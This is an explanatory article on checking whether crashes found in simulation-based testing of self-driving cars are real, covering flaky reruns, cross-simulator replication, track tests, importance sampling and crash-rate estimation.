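A person watching a crash, or a language model given a description or pictures of the scene, can judge whether the other driver had any reason to act that way. But the evidence for such ratings is weak. Song and colleagues found very few studies that evaluate the realism of test scenarios, and no standard way to measure it. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) warns that expert judgements of whether a simulated car behaved correctly depend on the expert's experience and can be subjective. The same probably applies to judgements of realism.

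Developers should therefore measure how well their raters agree, and allow for chance. Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 crashes realistic, and they agree on 84. Two people who handed out the same numbers of labels at random would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of crashes. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, compares the actual agreement with this chance level:

κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11.

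Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0, so these ratings are almost worthless despite the 84%.

Raters can also agree and be wrong. Ten answers from the same language model are not independent, since the model may make the same mistake each time. The developer can test the raters by mixing recorded near-crashes into the set without telling them. If the raters call a third of these real events unrealistic, the developer should not delete a simulated crash just because they reject it.

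### Ten runs of the same test

Many simulators give different results when a developer repeats the same test. Amini and colleagues ran 1,000 random tests ten times each in four set-ups, and 100 tests ten times each in a fifth, slower one. They counted a test as unstable if it passed in some runs and failed in others.

| Driving software and simulator | Unstable on distance to other vehicles | Unstable on the worst requirement |
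|---|---|---|
| CARLA's built-in driver | 6.6% | 16.3% |
| Pylot in CARLA | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Transfuser in CARLA | 4% | 40% |
| Built-in driver of the simulator BeamNG | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| The same driver alone on a one-lane road | – | 0.9% |

These are shares of all tests, and the share among failures can be much higher. Running each test once with Pylot revealed 19 in which the ego vehicle hit or nearly hit another vehicle, and running each ten times revealed 66. If these counts cover the same 1,000 tests as the table, 64 of the 66 were unstable and only two failed in every run.

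Other studies also found unstable tests, at very different rates. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, found a third of their CARLA scenarios potentially unstable. It mentions simulator bugs and the rendering engine as causes. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) adds two other causes, physics calculations and programs that run in parallel.

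The driving software can also make results vary between identical tests. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated identical tests of Apollo five times in a deterministic simulator, and the ego vehicle took a different path each time. They attribute this to Apollo or to its connection with the simulator.

A search makes the problem of spurious crashes worse because it keeps the most dangerous results. If 1 in 200 runs ends in a spurious crash, a search with 2,000 runs will find about ten, and a genetic algorithm will then use them as parents for new scenarios.

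Some developers discard unstable tests, as the 2022 test-selection study did with 1% to 5% of its tests. This can hide real weaknesses, because a planner may hit a pedestrian only when a detection arrives a tenth of a second late. Amini and colleagues watched 40 unstable tests. In 28 of them, the runs differed only slightly and all looked normal. In 11, a vehicle lost control, usually because the ego vehicle suddenly started to spin. Amini and colleagues would exclude only the remaining test, which broke the laws of physics, and investigate the other 39.

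Reruns are best used to estimate how often a crash happens. If a crash does not recur in ten reruns, its true rate could still be as high as 26%, because a crash with that rate has about a 5% chance of not recurring in ten reruns (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

### The same pedestrian in two simulators

Reruns can't reveal an error that the simulator makes every time, such as a camera model that never shows pedestrians clearly. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested for such errors with two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They used a real system that warns drivers about pedestrians but doesn't brake. The search used NSGA-II to vary the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed.

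They ran the search 40 times in each simulator, which gave 400 scenarios from each, all collisions or near misses. A scenario counted as a failure if the system also did not detect the pedestrian. They then ran every scenario in the other simulator.

| Failures found in | Number | Also failures in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

A single replication rate would have been misleading, because the result depends so much on which simulator is used first. A developer who started with Pro-SiVIC would conclude that the simulators largely agree, but one who started with PreScan would conclude the opposite.

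Of the 151 PreScan failures that disappeared, 106 did so because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. For these, the developer can shift the pedestrian's start time by a few tenths of a second and see whether the failure returns. In the other 45, the two still came close but the system detected the pedestrian, so the developer needs to compare the simulated sensor data with real recordings.

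The failures also appeared to have different causes in the two simulators, so an engineer using only one could easily have investigated the wrong cause. In PreScan, most failures occurred when the car was driving faster than 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, failures depended mainly on the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only clear pattern in both was that the system always failed at 72 km/h or more.

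Some methods prioritize failures that occur in two simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) argues that tests on which two simulators agree should be more reliable. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) combined two simulators in this way to test lane keeping, and together they predicted failures on a digital twin, a virtual copy of a physical system, better than either did alone. But keeping only the failures that occur in both simulators would have removed 151 of PreScan's 229 failures, including any that only PreScan simulated correctly.

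### SimFusion: a cheap simulator and a detailed one

Running every scenario in two detailed simulators at least doubles the computing time. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) combines a fast simulator with a detailed one. The fast simulator moves the ego vehicle with a simple motion model, while the detailed one simulates the vehicle's physics and, for one of the two driving systems, its laser scanner.

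They first ran 592 scenarios in both simulators and trained a classifier to predict from a scenario's parameters whether both would give the same pass or fail result. During the search, a scenario runs in the faster simulator if the predicted probability of a match is above 80%, and in the detailed one otherwise. The next table gives the average number of failures per search that the detailed simulator confirmed, with the same time limit for each method.

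| Scenario | Cheap only | Detailed only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 16.7 | 76.2 | 246.8 |
| Cut-in | 0 | 128.7 | 177.3 |
| Motorway lane change | 6.2 | 16.2 | 43.8 |

In six cut-in searches with 3,675 runs, the simplified simulator found no failures that were confirmed in the detailed one. This is a strong reason not to search only in a simplified simulator.

In the cut-in searches, SimFusion ran slightly fewer scenarios than the detailed simulator alone, but the driving systems failed in a larger share of them, so its advantage doesn't come mainly from saving time. Mixing the simulators also seems to matter more than the prediction. When Sorokin and colleagues compared SimFusion with choosing the simulator at random, its lead shrank to 17% for one driving system and 22% for the other. Random mixing would therefore account for about 70% of the gain over detailed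 simulation alone. Mixing may help because the two simulators' scores guide the search to different places.

The two simulators gave the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. Most of these matching results were passes, and both simulators showed a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. The paper gives conflicting figures on whether the simpler simulator misses more failures than it falsely reports, but it does miss some. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of its passes in the detailed simulator, 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% in the lane-change scenario.

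"Failure" is also defined broadly. In the lane-change scenario, it includes not reaching the goal, even if nothing came close to the ego vehicle. The method also assumes the detailed simulator is correct. The lane-change tests used BeamNG, which was the least stable simulator in the study by Amini and colleagues, although Sorokin and colleagues saw little instability in their own preliminary tests.

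### From the simulator to the test track

Fremont and colleagues checked simulated failures with a real car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The car, driven by the Apollo self-driving software, turned right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy crossed the road, paused and then continued. The search varied when the dummy started, how far it moved before pausing and how long it paused.

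They simulated 1,294 cases on a detailed virtual copy of the site. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other, which puts the pedestrian about 0.4 m from the front bumper. Only 2% of the cases were unsafe. For the track tests, they selected two unsafe cases, three that passed but lay close to failures, and two that passed comfortably.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
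|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but close to failures | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 5 | 0 |

Simulated failures recurred in 62.5% of runs, and simulated passes remained safe in 93.3%, so the simulation was useful for choosing tests. But the recurrence rate is based on only eight runs, and even if they were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%.

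Individual runs varied widely. In one case the closest distance was 5.85 m in simulation, but 1.94 m in one track run and 6.36 m in another. Fremont and colleagues list possible reasons, including GPS errors in the starting position, a slight slope that the simulator may have modelled badly, sparser laser data in simulation, and different computers running Apollo.

A failure that recurs on the track doesn't always have the same cause. In one run of the first unsafe case, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second and hit it. In another run of the same case, it detected the dummy but alternated between giving way and going first. Fixing only the detection fault would leave the planning fault in place.

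The track work took about eight people a full day, half for setting up and half for around 25 runs. The dummy could not start automatically when the car reached a certain distance, so someone had to start it by hand after a countdown. Some of the simulated failures were too hard to reproduce with this equipment.

A track test checks the car, its sensors and the road, but the dummy pedestrian moves exactly as programmed. If the simulated pedestrian behaved unrealistically, the dummy will too, so a collision on the track doesn't show that a real pedestrian would behave that way.

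### Ten crashes, seven checks

The following example uses invented results to show how the checks work together. Suppose a search has found ten crashes, and a reference driver could have avoided all of them.

| | Found crash | Result of the checks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A car in the next lane steers by 5° at 30 m/s and hits the ego vehicle | Physical limits: it needs 29 m/s² of sideways acceleration | Remove |
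| 2 | The car ahead loses 8 m/s in a tenth of a second | Physical limits: it brakes at 80 m/s² | Remove |
| 3 | A car cuts in and brakes at 8 m/s² to a standstill | No recorded driver did this, but raters think an animal could explain it | Keep |
| 4 | A car copies three lane changes and then rams the ego vehicle | No recorded driver did this, and raters see no reason for it | Remove |
| 5 | A car drives into an ego vehicle that has stood in full view for ten seconds | It matches the commonest type in the crash records, but the driver model ignores the ego vehicle | Remove |
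| 6 | The ego vehicle spins on a straight road and hits a parked car | No crash in ten reruns | Set aside |
| 7 | The ego vehicle hits a pedestrian who hesitates | Four crashes in ten reruns; in the second simulator, only if the pedestrian starts 0.4 s later | Keep |
| 8 | The ego vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian at dusk | Ten crashes in ten reruns, none in the second simulator or in six track runs | Set aside |
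| 9 | The slow planner hits a car that cuts in at 12 m | It recurs in both simulators and on the track | Keep |
| 10 | The ego vehicle slides into another lane on a wet bend | No slide in the second simulator, whose tyre model matches measurements | Remove |

A scenario should not be kept just because it matches crash records. Crash 5 was a rear-end collision, which is a common type in California, but it happened only because the simulated driver could not react.

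For crash 3, the developer should add the animal to the simulation and run it again. The original scenario left the animal out, and a real planner might detect it and slow down early.

Crash 9 is too fast for GoMentum Station, which limits speeds to below 30 mph (13.4 m/s). The developer can keep the 12 m gap and the 8 m/s closing speed but lower the ego vehicle's speed to 12 m/s and the other car's to 4 m/s. The slow planner still hits the other car at 5.7 m/s. This version tests the planner's delay and braking, but the planner may behave differently at motorway speed.

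Crashes 6 and 8 should stay on file, because a crash rate of up to 26% is still possible after ten reruns without a crash, and a rate of up to 39% after six safe track runs. Rerunning both scenarios after each change to the driving software or the simulator takes only computing time.

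## What a found crash says about risk on the road

Three of the ten crashes in the last example passed the checks. They give the developer faults to fix, but they don't show how often the planner would crash on a road, because the search selected the cases. In Zhou's tests, the same planner crashed about five times as often under the annealing search as in random runs. The random runs don't give a crash rate for real traffic either, because random draws from a grid are as likely to pick a rare situation as a common one.

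To estimate a crash rate, a developer has to know how likely the events in each run are in real traffic and how likely they were in the test.

### Weighting each crash by how rare it is

*Importance sampling* combines these two probabilities. Let *x*ᵢ stand for everything the simulated agents do in run *i*, *P*(*x*ᵢ) for its probability in real traffic and *q*(*x*ᵢ) for its probability in the test. *I*ᵢ is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. After *n* runs, the estimated crash probability is

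*P*(crash) ≈ (1/*n*) Σᵢ *I*ᵢ *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ).

Suppose drivers brake hard immediately after 1 in 10,000 real cut-ins, but the test makes this happen after 1 in 10. The developer simulates 10,000 cut-ins, and 200 end in a crash, all of them with hard braking. The raw crash rate is 2%. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, so the estimated real crash rate is 200 × 0.001/10,000, or 2 in 100,000 cut-ins. A simpler calculation gives the same answer. About 1,000 runs included hard braking and a fifth of those crashed, so the estimate is a fifth of 1 in 10,000, or 2 in 100,000.

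With 200 crashes, the standard error is about 7% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would also need about 200 crashes for that precision, which would take 10 million runs.

This saving applies only to the kinds of crashes the developer expected. A run without hard braking has a weight of 0.9999/0.9 ≈ 1.1, so one crash among those 9,000 runs would have raised the estimate from 2 to 13 in 100,000. By the 3/*p* rule, 9,000 runs without a crash show only that crashes without hard braking happen in fewer than about 33 of 100,000 cut-ins. The test is therefore a poor measure of the total risk of cut-ins, although it measures the risk from hard braking well.

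The formula also needs a known *q*, which a genetic algorithm doesn't provide. The algorithm builds later scenarios from earlier results, so it is hard to calculate how likely it was to propose a particular cut-in. The developer can still use its crashes to decide which behaviours to make more common in a separate importance-sampling test.

### Errors in the traffic model go straight into the estimate

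If drivers really brake hard in 1 of 1,000 cut-ins, every weight is ten times larger and the estimate rises to 2 in 10,000. No one could detect the mistake from the simulation alone, and more runs would only make the wrong figure more precise.

Frequencies of rare behaviour are hard to measure. If the 1 in 10,000 figure comes from two cases of hard braking in 20,000 recorded cut-ins, the 95% range for the true frequency is about 0.1 to 3.6 in 10,000. The crash estimate could then be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 in 100,000. The 7% error from the simulation is negligible compared with that thirtyfold range.

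Developers often fill such gaps with a formula fitted to ordinary driving, and the choice of formula determines how often extreme behaviour occurs. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) found in large simulations that a normal distribution significantly underestimated the crash rate, while a shifted power law, which makes large deviations much more common, gave a rate statistically indistinguishable from the real one.

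### Letting an algorithm find the dangerous behaviour

In the cut-in example, the developer knew in advance which behaviour to make more common. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly and colleagues used an algorithm to find which behaviour to make more common. *Rare-event simulation* refers to methods that estimate very small probabilities without waiting for the events to happen by chance.

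Their scenario has the ego vehicle and five other cars on 2 km of Californian motorway. Neural networks trained on recordings of motorway traffic drive the other cars. The algorithm can change the cars' starting positions, directions and speeds, and also 404 numbers inside the network, which alter the driving style. It uses the *cross-entropy method*, which repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the current distribution.
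2. Pick the most dangerous runs, such as the 1% with the smallest TTC.
3. Weight these by *P*/*q* and shift the distribution so that runs like them become more common.

After training, the other cars tended to box in the ego vehicle, and those behind it drove 20% faster. The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as ordinary sampling.

That figure leaves out the runs used for training. For one planner, O'Kelly and colleagues estimated the probability that the time to collision falls below 0.14 s. With 100,000 runs each, ordinary sampling gave 20 ± 14 in a million and the cross-entropy method gave 20 ± 9. But the cross-entropy method had also used 100 rounds of 5,000 runs to learn its distribution. If all 600,000 runs had gone into ordinary sampling, its error would have been about 4.5 in a million, half that of the cross-entropy method. For a planner that drives from camera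 images, training took only 20,000 runs, and the method did better than ordinary sampling on the rarest events even with those runs included.

### Changing one car at a time

Weights become a problem in longer drives because a run's weight is the product of the weights of all the agents' choices. Suppose the test makes each choice more or less likely by a factor of 1.1. After 200 choices, a run's weight is typically a factor of about 4 above or below the median, and after 2,000 it is a factor of about 70, so a handful of runs determine the estimate.

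Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoid this by leaving nearly all of the traffic alone. Their program changes the behaviour of at most one car at a time, and only at moments when that car could cause a crash. Once per simulated second, it goes through these steps:

1. For each car near the ego vehicle, it looks up how often recorded drivers chose each of 33 actions in that situation. The actions are 31 accelerations and a lane change to either side.
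2. It estimates how likely each action is to lead to a crash. The IDM and MOBIL stand in for the planner, whose behaviour the program doesn't know.
3. It multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products for each car and selects the car with the highest total.
4. It draws that car's action partly from the recorded frequencies and partly in proportion to the products. All other cars follow the recorded frequencies.

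The table shows invented numbers for a selected car, with half of the draws from each source.

| Action | Recorded frequency | Chance of a crash | Product | Frequency in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | 0.4945 | 2 |
| Brake | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| Cut in | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.0004 | 0.4005 | 0.0025 |

The test makes the cut-in 400 times as common, and gives it a small weight to correct for this. Drawing half of the actions from the recorded frequencies protects against errors in the stand-in. If this planner can crash even when the other car holds its speed, the test still simulates that case about half the time.

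The program changed only about 1.5% of the actions near the ego vehicle, roughly six per mile. Neither of the two planners tested crashed in 2,000 km of ordinary simulation. With the altered traffic, the planner trained by reinforcement learning crashed in 4.6% of its 400 m runs, or about once every 5.4 miles. After weighting, its estimated rate was one crash in 1.54 million miles, so quoting the raw figure would overstate the risk by a factor of nearly 300,000.

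### Training on the moments that matter

The 2021 program uses a fixed rule for how often the selected car attacks. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues train a neural network to choose the probability of an attack at each moment. They reward the network for making the estimated crash rate as precise as possible, so causing more crashes does not by itself increase the reward.

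Dense reinforcement learning deletes the steps in which no crash is close and joins the rest, so that uneventful moments don't outweigh the useful ones in training. The researchers first tried this on a simpler task, in which eight cars are controlled to make the ego vehicle crash as often as possible. Deleting 99.3% of the steps let the network learn the task, while the same algorithm made no progress on the full data.

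In one training variant, the network learned from runs that it had steered itself. Crashes became much more common during training, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate, so the final method collects its training runs with a fixed rule.

The next table compares how many runs each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

| Test | Ordinary simulation | Altered traffic | Speed-up |
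|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method, planner using the IDM and MOBIL | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| 2021 method, planner trained by reinforcement learning | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |
| Dense method, 400 m on a two-lane motorway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Dense method, 25 km on a three-lane motorway | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Dense method, real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |

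In the last test, a car running Autoware drove on a real track and responded to virtual traffic. The 25 million ordinary runs were calculated and never driven, so there is no independent result to compare with the estimate from 156 runs.

For the 400 m motorway runs, Feng and colleagues could compare the weighted results with 234 million ordinary tests. The two agreed on the crash rate, the types of crash and the impact speeds. But at 1.58 crashes per 10 million tests, the ordinary simulation contained only about 37 crashes, which is enough to check the overall rate to within roughly 30% but too few to check each type of crash closely.

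The agreement is also evidence only for the weighting, because both sides of the comparison use the same traffic model. Simulated cars in these two studies never brake harder than 4 m/s². A driver who cuts in and brakes at 8 m/s² cannot appear in either kind of simulation, so both would leave out the resulting crashes and still agree perfectly.

A network that generates failures can also miss some of them. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) therefore scores its generated sensor errors on the share of runs that crash, how well the crashes match the system's most common real failures, and how much of the variety in real failures they cover. The last two measures require a set of failures from ordinary simulation, which is hard to get for a planner that rarely crashes.

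### Adding human mistakes to the traffic

Traffic models trained on everyday driving produce too few human errors. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds them by hand. At every step, each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which can lead to a careless cut-in or a collision at a roundabout. The program then adjusts the frequency of each kind of error until the mix of crashes resembles the one in accident statistics. Each adjustment is based on the assumption that doubling an error's frequency doubles the crashes it causes. Because this holds only for small changes, the program keeps each new frequency between half and twice the old one, reruns the traffic and adjusts again.

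Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, report 2.93 crashes per million miles for simulated human drivers, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. Their driver model is a better basis for a crash rate than the Intelligent Driver Model, but the close match is weak evidence of realism because the method tunes the simulated drivers' errors to crash statistics. Simulated drivers who look away too often and recover too well could produce the same rate. Those two inaccuracies might no longer cancel out around an ego vehicle that drives differently from a person.

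Anyone implementing the method should use the 2021 paper's formula for the selected car's actions. The version printed in 2026 multiplies a set of probabilities by 3,000, so they no longer add up to one.

The estimated rate for Autoware was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that the testing took around 3,500 laps of a simulated test site and 936 hours of running time. Even if the traffic model exaggerated the danger tenfold, Autoware would still crash about 100 times as often as a human driver. If a planner's estimated rate were half the human rate, though, an underestimate by a factor of two would mean it was no safer than a human driver.

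The laps also revealed faults the testers had not been looking for. Autoware sometimes got stuck after swerving slightly for a car entering a small roundabout. Its developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it. Autoware also took its right of way even when other drivers were clearly not going to stop. At one junction, it stopped in the middle of a left turn for a car facing a red light.

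### When no crash turns up

If the runs are independent draws from realistic traffic, the 3/*p* rule applies. The planners in the 2021 study went 2,000 km (1,243 miles) without a crash, which supports only the claim that they crash less than once every 414 miles. Their estimated crash rates were more than a thousand times lower than that limit.

With importance sampling, the claim about risk depends on which behaviour the test made more common. If none of the 1,000 cut-ins with hard braking had ended in a crash, the risk from hard braking would be below 3 in 10 million cut-ins, but the upper limit on the risk from all other causes would still be 33 in 100,000.

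A guided search doesn't provide such a limit, because its runs are not independent draws from traffic. If 10,000 runs produce no crash, the developer can report only that this algorithm found none with this traffic model, danger score and set of parameters. To test the search itself, the developer can plant a known fault in the planner, such as the hesitation at gaps between 30 and 34 m, and repeat the search. If 20 out of 20 searches find it, the chance that a search misses that fault is below about 14% at 95% confidence, because 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. This result is little evidence that the search would find other kinds of fault.

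Liu and colleagues try to draw a stronger conclusion from passed tests. For cut-ins, they chose 36 combinations of gap and speed difference, spaced more densely where the ego vehicle has to brake harder, and ran each three times. If no run ends in a crash, they certify the planner's cut-in skill with 95% confidence. This figure depends on the assumption that a planner which passes one case also passes similar ones. In their cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. Li and colleagues found failures on easier cases, which makes this assumption doubtful. Three safe runs of one case also rule out only crash probabilities above 63% for that case, at 95% confidence.

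The two versions of the study show how easily such a pass can become a fail. Autoware passed 6 of 14 skills in both, but not the same six. It crashed in 14 of 46 cut-in cases in 2025 and passed all 36 in 2026. When merging into a roundabout, it had no crashes in 40 cases in 2025 but failed in 2026. The choice of cut-in cases had changed, which may explain part of the difference, but the roundabout test had 40 cases both times.

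### What one carmaker uses

Practitioners at the carmaker that Song and colleagues studied said they already use some of these methods, such as *subset simulation*, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Suppose 1 run in 10 has a TTC below 3 s, 1 in 10 of those falls below 2 s, and so on for six levels, the last of which is a crash. The crash probability is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 runs per level, the developer needs about 6,000 runs instead of millions. To get enough runs at each level, the method makes small random changes to the dangerous scenarios it already has. It keeps the changed versions that are still dangerous enough, at a rate that depends on how common they are in traffic.

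The practitioners named high-dimensional scenario spaces as the main limitation of these techniques. They had the same doubt about many of the academic search tools, because even a simple scenario needs many parameters and the papers often don't make clear which ones the search covers. Besides realism and the company's log-based scenarios, they raised the difficulty of fitting the tools into an existing test system, which takes a lot of engineering because several of them chain together a traffic model, an image generator and other programs. They also said there is no common framework for comparing the tools, so a company can't easily tell which would be worth the effort.

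Researchers and practitioners also seem to be working on different questions. The practitioners listed 12 open problems, which five of them rated for importance and urgency. One of the two top-rated problems was how to argue that testing is complete for driving systems built as one large neural network. Of the 17 papers that Song and colleagues selected, 16 were about generating critical scenarios and one addressed completeness. The company already has ways to find difficult situations but much less help in deciding when to stop testing.

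The practitioners saw value in calculating the hardest case a vehicle can still pass, because differences between planners show up most clearly near that limit. They also saw a use for searching for situations where a new software version behaves worse than the old one. This comparison doesn't require a crash rate, so errors in the frequency of rare behaviour matter less.

These are the views of one company. Waymo, Cruise and Aurora have published outlines of their safety processes, but Liu and colleagues found that the details of the tests remain largely inaccessible.

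### What the standards cover

Several standards address parts of this problem. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a sensor that stops working. ISO 21448 covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, meaning the risks from a system that isn't good enough even when nothing is broken, such as failing to detect a pedestrian with working cameras. ISO 34502 adds a framework for testing this with scenarios. UL 4600 provides methods for assessing a *safety case*, the developer's full argument that the vehicle is safe enough.

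A found crash fits easily into this kind of evidence. The slow planner's crash at 12 m is a scenario in which the system works as designed and still fails, and rerunning it after the repair can show that the fault is gone. Even a long list of crashes whose faults have been repaired doesn't give a crash rate. Neither does the careful-driver model in UN Regulation 157, which is used only to determine whether a particular crash was avoidable.

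Liu and colleagues argue that existing standards focus too much on the vehicle's own systems and on predefined scenarios. They want independent testers to estimate an overall crash rate as well, and wrote in October 2026 that no systematic programme for this exists. They are promoting their own method, but the cut-in example supports their argument. A planner could pass every scenario on a list and still crash too often if the list leaves out something common. An assessor would need to see the behaviour frequencies used to calculate any crash rate, and how much the rate changes when they do.
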